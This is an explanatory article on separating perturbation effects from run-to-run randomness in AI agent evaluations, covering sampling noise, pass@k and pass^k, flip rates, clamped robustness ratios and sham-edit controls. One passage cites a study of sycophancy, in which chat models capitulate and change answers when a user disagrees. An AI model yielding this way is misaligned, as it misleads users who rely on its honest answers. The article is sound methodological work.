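# Separating perturbation effects from run-to-run randomness in agent evaluations

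## Why the same agent passes and fails the same task

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model use tools. It receives a request in ordinary language, chooses an action such as querying a database or editing a file, reads the result, and chooses again until it stops. Developers compare agents by counting how many tasks each completes from a fixed set. A robustness test gives an agent the same tasks twice, once unchanged and once with a disturbance, such as a reworded request or a tool that sometimes fails. The difference between the two scores is meant to measure the harm caused by the disturbance, but it also includes random variation between runs. An agent that completes a task on one run may fail it on the next with the same request, tools and settings.

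### The parts of an agent test

In one example, a customer writes to an online shop that a parcel arrived damaged and asks for a refund. The agent can look up orders, check the customer's identity, issue small refunds, send a confirmation or hand the case to a human. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, sketches a similar test. The *task* consists of the request, the shop's database at the start, and the conditions for success, which are that the final database shows the refund as processed and the ticket as resolved. The *grader* is the program, model or person that checks those conditions.

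A *run* is one complete, graded attempt by the agent at one task. Anthropic calls this a "trial", and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) uses "sample". A *pass over the task set* is one run of every task, and the usual benchmark score is the share of those runs that succeed.

An agent here is a model plus its scaffold (also called a harness), the software that assembles the model's input text, carries out its tool calls and ends the run. A test always measures the two together, so the same model in a different scaffold counts as a different agent.

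A *perturbation* is a deliberate change to the request, the tools or the environment that leaves the task solvable. The customer might write the same complaint in clumsy English, or the order lookup might return an error on the first call and work on the second. A competent agent can still pay the refund in both cases.

A perturbation may change an agent's *success probability* on a task, $p$, which is the share of runs that would succeed if the agent repeated the task endlessly under fixed conditions. We can't observe $p$ directly because a single run yields only a success or a failure. An agent with $p = 0.7$ on the refund task still fails it three times in ten. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) states that "One run is a sample". Repeated runs of a task give an estimate of its $p$, and the mean of these estimates over all tasks is the agent's score.

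The *run-to-run variance* is how much outcomes vary between repeated runs. For a pass-or-fail task it equals $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's probability of passing. This is zero when the agent always passes or always fails, and largest, at 0.25, when $p$ is one half. Noise therefore comes from tasks that the agent passes on some runs and fails on others.

### Where the randomness comes in

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) sorts the sources of variation by the system layer where they enter, starting with the model's choice of words and moving outward. This section follows the same order.

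**Token sampling.** A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_T(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that flattens the distribution when it is high and sharpens it when it is low. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and the model computes a new set of scores for the next one. Hydari and Iqbal work through an example that fits the refund agent. The model is about to name its next action, and four candidates have the scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. (The example treats each action's name as one token, where a real model would use several.)

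| Next action | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate to a human | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, the agent escalates the case to a human at this point in about one run out of five. The software generates a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and picks the option whose assigned range contains it. For example, 0.60 selects the lookup and 0.70 selects the escalation.

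**Numerical differences in serving.** The scores themselves can vary slightly between runs. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so $(a+b)+c$ and $a+(b+c)$ can differ in the last digit. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that a server processes requests from many users together in a batch to save time, and that its graphics processors add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The size of the refund request's batch depends on how many other requests the server is handling, so it can differ each time the request is sent. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that names this varying load as the main reason nearly all hosted models give inconsistent answers.

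Such differences are tiny, and they matter only where two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one answer to a question, the token "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%. In another answer to the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two texts diverged from there, although the software took the top token each time. This is why a temperature of 0 does not remove the spread. Across twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. That figure should not be applied to agents, because Yuan and colleagues changed the hardware on purpose and AIME'24 has only 30 questions, so a change in three answers can shift accuracy by 10 points.

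**Live tools and timing.** The agent's environment can also change the result. A web page or database value may have changed since the last run, or an interface may time out. Test designers avoid much of this by giving the agent a sealed copy of the software, but the machines running that copy can still cause failures. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the infrastructure error rate was 5.8% when each task ran in a container with a strict memory limit and 0.5% with no limit. Under the strict limit, a momentary spike in memory use was enough to kill the container. Many of the killed runs would probably have failed anyway, so the crashes affected the score less than the error rates suggest.

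The success rate was 6 points higher with unlimited resources than under the strict limits. This difference comes from the set-up rather than rerun noise, but it would still distort a robustness test if the perturbed runs happened to get fewer resources. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates drift with the time of day, probably because the model's interface responds more slowly at busy hours, but has not measured this. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* handles the most obvious cases. Before counting successes, it separates out runs that ended in exhausted credit, a dead sandbox or no tool calls.

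**Simulated users.** Benchmarks such as τ-bench, which covers retail support and airline booking, use a second language model to play the customer, and its replies are randomly sampled, like the agent's. In a refund task, the simulated customer may give the order number at once in one run, but complain at length and give it only when asked in the next. The agent then faces two different conversations, even though the test's records list them as the same task.

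Some of the variation can come from the grader. A program that inspects a shop's database always returns the same verdict for the same final state, but a language model judging whether a reply was polite may give different verdicts on the same reply. The size of this effect depends on the benchmark, and in the one case where the breakdown is known, the grader adds less variation than the agent. *AgentLens* (2026), a coding-agent benchmark that combines fixed checks with judge scores, ran one configuration of the model GLM-5.1 five times. Its quality index, on a scale of 0 to 100, had a standard deviation of 0.94, and 60.5% of the variance came from the fixed checks, which test whether the agent reached a correct final state. Of 32 combinations of scenario and persona, 15 passed those checks in every run, one failed in every run, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. *AgentLens*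 chose GLM-5.1 because it was inconsistent enough to expose variance, so a stronger model would probably have mixed results on fewer than half of the combinations.

A grader can also hide variation between runs. A fixed test suite gives the same score to every program that passes it, however the agent produced the program. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore concludes that tightly clustered scores over repeated runs show that the grader is stable, but don't establish whether the agent is.

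### From one token to a different outcome

In an ordinary chat a different token usually means a different turn of phrase. In an agent the text becomes an action, and the action changes what the model reads next. Hydari and Iqbal describe this as a loop. Each round starts from a state, which is everything the system can use at that point: the goal, the conversation so far, retrieved documents, the available tools and the condition of the environment. The model generates a text from this state, and the scaffold parses the text into an action. The environment returns an observation, and all of this goes into the state for the next round. If the refund agent looks up the order, it gets a delivery date and an amount and can then issue the refund. If it escalates, the case joins a queue for human staff, no refund appears in the database, and the grader records a failure.

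*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the same agent that diverged on the same task. The task came from Django, a widely used Python web framework. The agent had to add a method to Django's Paginator class, which divides a long list into pages, so that a programmer could loop over the pages directly. The agent ran the model Qwen3-32B in a small scaffold, nano-agent, at temperature 0. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code".

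In the "search" run, the agent assumed the file path `django/core/paginator.py` and searched inside that file. In the "check" run, it searched the whole `django/core/` directory and so saw more of the surrounding code. It found the right file both times. In the "search" run, it then inserted the new method where it broke Python's syntax, and the tests failed. In the "check" run, it inserted the method in the right place, and the tests passed.

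The case shows a complete path from a trivial difference in wording to opposite grades, but it does not show that the choice of verb decided the outcome. Both branches might succeed half the time, and the faulty insertion might have come from a later random draw. To find out, one would have to restart many runs from each side of the fork and compare how often they succeed.

Such forks are common. When DeepSWE-preview, a coding model derived from Qwen3-32B, ran on nano-agent at its recommended temperature, half of the pairs of runs had diverged by the fifth token. Most pairs of runs on a task still end with the same grade, so early divergence affects the outcome only on some tasks.

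### How far scores move

The Django runs come from an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks taken from real issues in software repositories. Automated tests decide whether the agent's change works. The experiment combined three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and the larger Devstral-2) with two scaffolds, nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. Each pair ran at temperature 0 and at the temperature the model's developers recommend. Each of the twelve resulting configurations attempted the full task set ten times, for 60,000 runs in all.

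Across repeated passes of an unchanged configuration, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B on R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature averaged 23.9% over ten passes, with individual passes ranging from 21.4% to 26.4%. Devstral-2 on nano-agent, the best-scoring agent in the experiment, had the widest range, from 60.6% to 66.6%, so a higher score did not guarantee less variation. Because the range tends to widen as passes are added, the standard deviation is a better measure of this variation. It ran from 0.7 to 1.8 points across configurations, with a median of 1.5.

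Scores vary by only a point and a half, even though the agents' runs diverge at the fifth token, because each score combines the results of 500 tasks, and gains and losses on single tasks largely cancel. A task whose outcome differs between two runs, in either direction, is a *flip*, and many tasks can flip while the score stays the same.

### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures show how much an agent's results vary on single tasks. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs of a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all $k$ succeed, both averaged over tasks. For one task with success probability $p$, they are $1-(1-p)^k$ and $p^k$. With $p = 0.75$ and three runs, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 is about 42%. At $k = 1$, both equal the ordinary score.

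Since $p$ is unknown, evaluators estimate both from recorded runs. If a task has $n$ recorded runs and $s$ of them succeeded, the estimates for that task are

$$1-\binom{n-s}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k} \quad \text{for pass@}k, \qquad \binom{s}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k} \quad \text{for pass}^{\wedge}k$$

The left quotient is the fraction of all possible selections of $k$ of the $n$ runs in which every selected run failed, and the right quotient is the fraction in which every selected run succeeded. The benchmark figure is the mean over all tasks.

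For DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature, Bjarnason and colleagues obtained a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If an agent always solved the same 34.4% of tasks and never solved the rest, all three figures would be 34.4%. If it instead had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 would be 0.5%. The real agent falls between these two cases. It solves some tasks nearly every time, many almost never, and a large share on some runs but not others. Pass@5 counts tasks solved at least once in five runs and pass^5 counts tasks solved in all five, so the difference between them, 37.4%, is the share of tasks with mixed results. For Devstral-2 on nano-agent, pass@5 was 76.2% and pass^5 was 49.1%, so 27.1% of tasks had mixed results.

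### Outside coding

Repeated runs can also produce different scores on office work, not just on coding tasks with clean graders and sealed environments. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate business software through a web browser. Most of its 106 tasks take more than a hundred steps, and agents receive partial credit for intermediate results. On a task about a staff grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 0, 6 and 19 of 28 points in three runs. On an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 all three times.

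Shi and colleagues conclude that the environment cannot cause the differences between runs, because they reset the software to the same state before each one. This conclusion is slightly too strong, since a reset restores the data but not the speed at which pages load. Their own explanation is still plausible. At certain points, such as when the agent chooses which application to open first or whether to retry a failed step, a small difference commits it to one path. If it wastes fifty steps on that path, it has too few left to try another.

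These cases are hand-picked, so they show how large the variation can be, not how large it usually is. Across the four models that Shi and colleagues ran repeatedly, the best of three runs scored on average about 8 points higher than a single run. Pass/fail grading can also hide variation. None of Sonnet's three runs completed the grievance task, so a pass/fail grader would have recorded three identical failures and no variance.

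### Subtracting one noisy score from another

A robustness test compares two sets of runs, a *clean arm* without the perturbation and a *perturbed arm* with it. Suppose each arm runs every task once, which Bjarnason and colleagues describe as common practice. Each score then has its own noise, and subtracting one score from the other adds their variances. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1.5^2 + 1.5^2} \approx 2.1$ points. Even if the perturbation had no effect, roughly one test in three would show a gap of more than 2.1 points in either direction, and one in twenty would show a gap of more than 4.

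Across ten passes on R2E-Gym, Qwen3-32B's scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. If the best pass were used as the clean arm and the worst as the perturbed arm, the agent would appear to have lost almost a fifth of its successes to a perturbation, even though none was applied. Drawing exactly those two passes would take bad luck, but the same luck in the other direction would completely hide a real loss of five percentage points.

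## Defining the effect a perturbation test should measure

A tester needs an exact definition of the loss to tell a real loss from an unlucky run over the task set. The definition must use success probabilities, because scores partly depend on chance.

### Average effect and task-level shift

Number the tasks from 1 to $n$. Let $p_{i0}$ be the agent's success probability on task $i$ in the clean arm, and $p_{i1}$ its success probability on the same task in the perturbed arm. The *average effect* is the mean change:

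$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_{i1}-p_{i0})$$

A negative value means that the perturbation does harm overall. The *task-level shift* is the mean of the squared changes:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_{i1}-p_{i0})^2$$

Squaring removes the sign, so gains and losses add up in $S$, whereas they would cancel in $\Delta$. The shift $S$ is zero only if the perturbation leaves every task's success probability unchanged.

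The two quantities can differ widely because a disturbance may help on some tasks. Suppose the online shop changes the dates in its order database from "03/04/2026" to "3 April 2026". The refund agent stops misreading some delivery dates but starts making mistakes when sorting orders by date. If the gains match the losses, $\Delta$ is zero, although different customers now get their refunds. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) discusses the same problem in models shrunk to make them cheaper to run. Before its main experiments, it registered the hypothesis that average accuracy can stay nearly level while harmful and beneficial flips cancel, and it calls for both the net and the gross change.

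The meaning of $p_{i1}$ depends on how the tester produces the perturbation. With one fixed rewording per task, $p_{i1}$ is the success probability for that rewording. If a tool fails at random, $p_{i1}$ is an average over the failures that might occur. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses five paraphrases of each task, so its $p_{i1}$ is a mean over five versions, some of which may be harder for the agent than others.

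### A running example

Take an agent and 100 tasks in three groups. A perturbation harms only the middle group.

| Group | Tasks | Clean success probability | Perturbed success probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sometimes solved | 40 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Never solved | 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The expected score is 60% on clean runs and 54% on perturbed runs, so the average effect is −6 percentage points. The task-level shift is $0.4 \times 0.15^2 = 0.009$. Its square root, about 9.5 points, is in the same unit as the average effect and exceeds 6 points because the perturbation lowers the expected score on 40 tasks and leaves the rest unchanged.

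Some evidence suggests that perturbations mostly affect tasks where the agent is already inconsistent. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measured how often chat models change an answer when the user disagrees with it. A mildly worded opposing opinion raised the rate of changed answers by about 40 points more on questions where the model was nearly undecided than on questions where it was certain. In the most affected models, the certain questions still contributed about half of the total effect. A real perturbation may therefore also cause failures on tasks that the agent otherwise always solves, which the example leaves out for simplicity.

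### Why the flip rate misses the effect

A common summary of a robustness test is the flip rate, the share of tasks whose outcome changes between the clean and the perturbed run. In the running example, the flip rate can't detect the perturbation.

Two clean runs give the same outcome on the 40 tasks that the agent always solves and the 20 that it never solves. Each of the 40 middle tasks has success probability 0.5, so its outcome differs between the runs with probability $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. On average, the two runs therefore disagree on 20 tasks, or 20% of the total.

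Between a clean run and a perturbed one, a middle task goes from success to failure with probability $0.5 \times 0.65 = 0.325$ and from failure to success with probability $0.5 \times 0.35 = 0.175$. These sum to 0.5, so 20 tasks again flip on average and the flip rate is again 20%. Any value of $p_{i1}$ would give the same result. When the clean run has a 50% chance of success, the perturbed run disagrees with it half the time, even if the perturbation makes the task impossible.

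The effect appears only in the direction of the flips. From a clean run to a perturbed run, the agent loses 13 tasks and gains 7 on average, for a net change of −6. Between two clean runs, it would lose 10 and gain 10 on average. A significance test is needed to determine whether a single observed split of 13 to 7 exceeds chance.

Studies still define the flip rate without regard to the direction of the change. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) alters a question or the model's written reasoning and counts every instance whose answer changes. Its formula doesn't account for answers that would have changed on a rerun. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* objects that such a count treats a correction and a capitulation alike. In an agent test, the equivalents are a task the agent newly passes under the perturbation and a task it newly fails.

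Rerun flip rates can differ greatly between models. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) ran fourteen models twice on the same 294 queries and found that 221 of the 4,116 combinations of model and query flipped, or 5.37%. Gemini 3.7 Flash had no flips, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32, about 11% of its queries. An 11% flip rate under a perturbation would therefore be well above the rerun rate for Gemini 3.7 Flash but about the same as the rerun rate for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

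The same paper mixes up these units when it compares two ways of assigning queries to models. It treats their margin of 17 queries (5.78% of the total) as large enough because it exceeds the 5.37% flip rate. But the margin is a net difference, whereas the flip rate counts changes in both directions. At 5.37%, about 16 of 294 queries flip. If gains and losses are equally likely, those flips typically move a score by only 4 queries, or 1.4 percentage points. The flip rate is therefore too strict a noise floor for a difference in scores. In the running example, a tester who used it would dismiss a real loss of 6 points because 20% of tasks flip anyway.

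*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures the direction of the effect. It ran agents that operate a computer through its screen three times in an unchanged environment, then paired the first run with runs in two environments with only cosmetic changes. The net count of changes was −20 for Claude, −10 for GPT-5 and −1 for Kimi. Kimi's success rate on a single run rose slightly, from 50.8% to 51.6%. The paper attributes Kimi's small net change to its pass^3, which was already low (35.7%) without any perturbation. This explanation is weak because an agent that succeeds on half its runs has plenty of room to get worse. The cosmetic changes may have done Kimi little harm.

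### Subtracting the disagreement that chance produces

Flip rates become useful once the tester subtracts the flips that occur within each arm. Two runs of task $i$, one from each arm, disagree with probability

$$p_{i0}(1-p_{i1}) + p_{i1}(1-p_{i0}) = p_{i0} + p_{i1} - 2p_{i0}p_{i1}$$

Two clean runs disagree with probability $2p_{i0}(1-p_{i0})$ and two perturbed runs with probability $2p_{i1}(1-p_{i1})$. The average of these two is

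$$p_{i0}(1-p_{i0}) + p_{i1}(1-p_{i1}) = p_{i0} + p_{i1} - p_{i0}^2 - p_{i1}^2$$

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

$$p_{i0}^2 + p_{i1}^2 - 2p_{i0}p_{i1} = (p_{i1}-p_{i0})^2$$

Averaged over tasks, the right-hand side is the task-level shift $S$, so $S$ equals the cross-arm disagreement minus the average within-arm disagreement. In the running example, the cross-arm disagreement is 0.200. The within-arm disagreement is 0.200 for the clean arm and $0.4 \times 2 \times 0.35 \times 0.65 = 0.182$ for the perturbed arm. Subtracting their average, 0.191, from 0.200 gives 0.009, the same value as the definition gave directly.

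A second perturbation shows the opposite pattern. It makes 10 of the always-solved tasks impossible and 10 of the never-solved tasks certain to be solved, and it does not affect the middle group.

| | Clean rerun | Running example | Ten tasks swapped each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score in the second arm | 60% | 54% | 60% |
| Average effect | 0 | −6 points | 0 |
| Tasks lost / gained | 10 / 10 | 13 / 7 | 20 / 20 |
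| Cross-arm disagreement | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Average within-arm disagreement | 20% | 19.1% | 20% |
| Task-level shift | 0 | 0.009 | 0.20 |

The average effect detects the loss in the running example but misses the swap. The shift is large for the swap but barely above zero in the running example, where it amounts to less than one extra disagreement per hundred tasks. The average effect should therefore be the main quantity when testing whether an agent got worse. The shift is useful for testing whether the perturbation changed which tasks the agent can do.

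Estimating the shift also takes more runs. One run per task in each arm is enough for an unbiased estimate of the average effect, but measuring within-arm disagreement takes at least two. The estimated shift can be negative by chance, and rounding negative values up to zero makes the estimate positive on average even when the perturbation does nothing.

The derivation multiplies probabilities, so it assumes that runs of a task are independent. A slow server during one arm would break this assumption. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* acknowledges that its own two runs have this problem, so readers cannot tell a bad period at the service from models that flip more often.

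### Claims about these tasks and about new ones

A *fixed-task claim* is only about the tasks in the test, such as "this rewording lowers this agent's score by 6 points on these 100 tasks." A *new-task claim* is about the wider population of tasks they were sampled from, such as "rewording harms this agent's performance on customer-service work." A new-task claim needs stronger evidence because a different sample of tasks might have shown a different effect.

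*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the law of total variance to separate prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. In Wang's example, two models each always give the same answer to a given question. Model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, and model B gets 52. B is certainly better on these 100 questions, but across new samples of 100 questions, each model's number of correct answers has a standard deviation of 5, so a lead of two is weak evidence that B is better in general.

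In the running example, with one run per task in each arm, prediction noise gives the measured effect a standard error of $\sqrt{0.191/100}$, or 4.4 points. The 0.191 is the average within-arm disagreement, which equals the sum of the two arms' run-to-run variances. Unlimited reruns would reduce this error to zero and settle the fixed-task claim, but the new-task claim would still have a standard error of 0.7 points, because another 100 tasks might contain 35 or 45 vulnerable ones. This remaining error is $\sqrt{(S-\Delta^2)/100}$, so it depends on how much the effect varies across tasks.

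Data noise is about a sixth of prediction noise here. Wang found about the same ratio on SWE-bench Verified when comparing training runs that started from the same model. In both cases, most of the uncertainty comes from variation between reruns, so repeating runs reduces uncertainty even for claims about new tasks.

Wang considers new-task claims the right default because most evaluations use their questions to estimate an underlying ability. One exception is a driving test whose questions are public. A company that checks an agent on the 26 procedures it will actually perform likewise needs only the fixed-task claim. New-task claims also require tasks that resemble a random sample of the population, which few benchmarks provide. For τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

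### Absolute and relative drops

Let $C$ be the clean score and $P$ the perturbed score. The absolute drop is $C-P$, which is 6 points in the running example. The relative drop is $(C-P)/C$, which is 10%. The reason to divide by $C$ is that a weak agent has fewer successes to lose. An agent that solves 10% of its tasks cannot drop 20 points, however fragile it is.

The relative drop is also flawed, because it depends on tasks that the perturbation doesn't affect. Suppose a better version of the agent always solves the 20 tasks that used to be impossible and is otherwise unchanged. Under the perturbation, its score falls from 80% to 74%. The perturbation does the same harm on the same 40 tasks, and the absolute drop is still 6 points, but the relative drop shrinks to 7.5%, so the agent appears more robust only because it learned unrelated tasks.

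*AgentPerturb* (2026) uses the relative drop. It tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two agent benchmarks, APEX-Agents and Toolathlon, with twelve kinds of perturbation. The average relative drop was 21.8% on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon, and *AgentPerturb* concludes that scores fall more on Toolathlon once its lower clean scores are taken into account. That ranking depends on dividing by the clean score. When clean scores are equal, absolute and relative drops give the same order. For example, Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both had a clean score of 64.0 on APEX-Agents, and Qwen3.8-Max lost almost three times as much by either measure.

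Both measures still include luck from the agent's own randomness. *AgentPerturb* argues that any difference within a pair of runs comes from the perturbation, because both runs use the same scaffold and grader, but these controls don't remove the agent's randomness. With pass/fail grading, a change in one task's result moves a 25-task score by 4 percentage points. If all twelve perturbations are compared with the same clean runs, a lucky pass in those runs makes all twelve look harmful.

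Dividing by a noisy clean score also biases the ratio slightly upward. If the perturbation has no true effect, the expected value of $P/C$ is approximately $1 + \mathrm{Var}(C)/\mathbb{E}[C]^2$. For the running example with one pass over the task set per arm, this is 1.003, so the bias is negligible. The bias is larger for weak agents on small task sets, and the ratio is undefined if the agent solves no tasks in the clean arm.

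### The clamped ratio

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, propose twelve reliability metrics for agents. Three of them concern robustness, and all three have the form

$$R = \min\left(\frac{P}{C},\,1\right)$$

For fault robustness, the perturbed score comes from runs in which tool calls sometimes fail. For environment robustness, the test renames fields and changes formats in the tools' output. For prompt robustness, GPT-4o rewrites the request the way a hurried user might type it, with typos, abbreviations and fragments. Rabanser and colleagues chose a ratio so that the metric reflects relative degradation, which separates reliability from capability. The cap at 1 keeps the result on the 0-to-1 scale that all twelve metrics share.

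Capping the ratio at 1 makes random variation look like a performance loss, especially when the perturbation has little or no effect. Suppose the perturbation in the running example has no effect, and each arm consists of one pass over the task set. The perturbed score falls below the clean score in about 46% of such tests, and the ratio in those tests averages about 0.94. In the other tests, the perturbed score is equal or higher, and the capped ratio is exactly 1. Chance drops therefore lower the average, and chance gains cannot offset them. The expected ratio is about 0.97, which looks like a 3% loss. With the true effect of −6 points, the expected ratio is about 0.90, which is correct, because the perturbed score seldom exceeds the clean score and the cap rarely applies.

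The bias shrinks with more runs and grows with fewer tasks. Five passes per arm would raise the no-effect value to about 0.99. With only 26 tasks in the same mix of easy, middling and impossible, it would be about 0.95 with one pass per arm and just under 0.98 with five.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on those 26 airline tasks and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing and work with files. They ran each task five times to measure consistency, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it, and used five paraphrases of each task to measure prompt robustness. They don't report how many times they ran each task in the fault and environment tests, so the size of the bias in those scores is unknown. Their error bars show one standard error in each direction, which covers the true value only about two times in three. They cut the bars off at 0 and 1,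 so the bar for a score of 1.00 can extend only downwards.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard, lists a fault robustness of 1.00 for 8 of the 15 agents, including all three with accuracy below 30%. Environment robustness ranges from 0.82 to 1.00 and prompt robustness from 0.76 to 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues describe the fault and environment results as a ceiling effect and conclude that models handle technical failures gracefully. One reason for the ceiling is that scores are capped at 1, whatever an agent's results.

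The design of the fault test probably also contributes to the high scores. The test selects 20% of tool calls for a fault, but in the published pseudocode the wrapper around the tool retries each of these calls up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three retries fail with probability $0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.105$. If the actual code works this way, only about 2% of calls return an error to the agent, and a run with twenty calls has roughly a one-in-three chance of containing at least one error. High scores would then be weak evidence of how well agents cope with failing tools.

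On a small benchmark, a few tasks can produce a large difference in the ratio. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists an accuracy of 20.5% on the airline tasks, with scores of 1.000 for faults, 1.000 for prompts and 0.938 for the environment. Its *Claude 3.5 Haiku* page lists an accuracy of 42.3%, with scores of 0.806 for faults, 0.737 for prompts and 1.000 for the environment. The weaker agent looks much more robust, but the newer model solved 11 of 26 tasks, so its two low scores correspond to about two and three lost tasks. The older model's perfect scores show only that its accuracy did not fall, since the cap hides whether it stayed level or rose. Publishing $C$ and $P$ side by side would preserve this information and still let readers compute any ratio.

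Clipping had already caused an error in outcome consistency, another of the project's metrics. This metric is meant to run from 1, when all runs of a task end the same way, to 0, when half succeed and half fail. The first version used a variance estimate that was too large by a factor of $K/(K-1)$ for $K$ runs. Every task with mixed results therefore got a negative score, which the formula clipped to 0, so a task solved four times in five got the same score as one solved three times in five. The corrected formula, $(2\hat p-1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the observed success rate, gives these two tasks 0.36 and 0.04 and needs no clipping.

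## Choosing tasks and control runs

An agent may score lower under a perturbation by chance, because it reacts to any change in its input, or because of the specific change being tested. Control runs help distinguish these explanations.

### Three comparisons

Suppose the refund agent succeeds less often when the customer writes in clumsy English. The tester can repeat the original request unchanged, which is a *clean rerun*. The tester can also make a *sham edit* to the request, a harmless change about as large as the perturbation. Here that would be a fluent rewording that replaces as many words as the clumsy version does.

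| Clean runs compared with | What the tester changed | Possible reasons for a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Clean rerun | Nothing | Chance |
| Sham edit | The wording | Chance, or sensitivity to any rewording |
| Perturbation | The wording and its fluency | Chance, sensitivity to any rewording, or the clumsy English itself |

The *noise floor* is the difference in score between repeated runs under identical settings. If clumsy requests lower the score by clearly more than the noise floor, chance is an unlikely explanation, but any other rewording might have lowered it just as much. To attribute the drop to the clumsy English, the tester has to show that it reduces successes more than the sham edit does.

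### Gender swaps and paraphrases

A test of medical question answering shows how a sham edit can change a conclusion. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, and kept only questions where the patient's gender had no clinical relevance. They swapped every gendered word and counted how often a model changed its answer. For the sham edit, another model reworded one random sentence in each question, changing about the same share of tokens as the gender swap. A reasoning model with 8 billion parameters changed 14.9% of its answers after the gender swap and 14.1% after the sham edit. Chance alone would produce a difference that large more than one time in four. Without the sham edit, the 14.9% would look like gender bias.

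A model with 70 billion parameters changed 7.4% of its answers after gender swaps and 6.0% after paraphrases. Chance is a less likely explanation for this difference (p = 0.038), so the larger model may react to gender itself. Gender need not explain most of its changed answers, though, because paraphrasing changed almost as many.

No edit changes only one thing. Replacing "he" with "she" changes both the patient's gender and the tokens the model reads, and a model may be sensitive to those tokens regardless of their meaning. Yang and colleagues take this point from the theory of causal inference, where such an edit is called a compound treatment.

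They then re-examined MedPerturb, a benchmark whose original study had concluded that gender and writing style affect models more than they affect human experts. It contains 100 patient descriptions, each with three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient can manage at home, needs a visit, or needs resources such as laboratory tests. Each edit swaps the patient's gender, removes it, adds hedges such as "maybe", or adds exclamations and other colourful language. The four kinds of edit, three questions and two Llama models give 24 combinations to test.

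For the comparison with clean reruns, Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each original description and ten to each edited one, at temperature 0.7. They pooled each set of 20 answers, shuffled them between the two versions 10,000 times, and checked how often the shuffled sets differed as much as the real ones. In 14 of the 24 combinations, the edit changed the answers by more than would be expected from sampling noise. When the edits were compared with paraphrases instead, only two of those 14 still showed a distinguishable effect, and both were colourful-language edits on the smaller model.

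Yang and colleagues measured each combination in five ways, giving 120 tests against the paraphrases. They set the significance threshold at about 0.004 to account for the number of tests. At that threshold, 120 tests of edits with no specific effect would produce about 0.5 false positives on average. Only five tests were significant. All five involved colourful language on the smaller model, so they probably reflect a real effect.

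The fall from 14 combinations to 2 is partly due to a change of method. The rerun comparison used sampled answers, while the paraphrase comparison used the model's token probabilities and majority votes over three answers. It also set a harder condition, because an edit had to change the answers more than a paraphrase did, on average. Yang and colleagues don't try to separate these causes. With only 100 descriptions, the tests could also miss small effects, so they don't rule out effects in the other 12 combinations.

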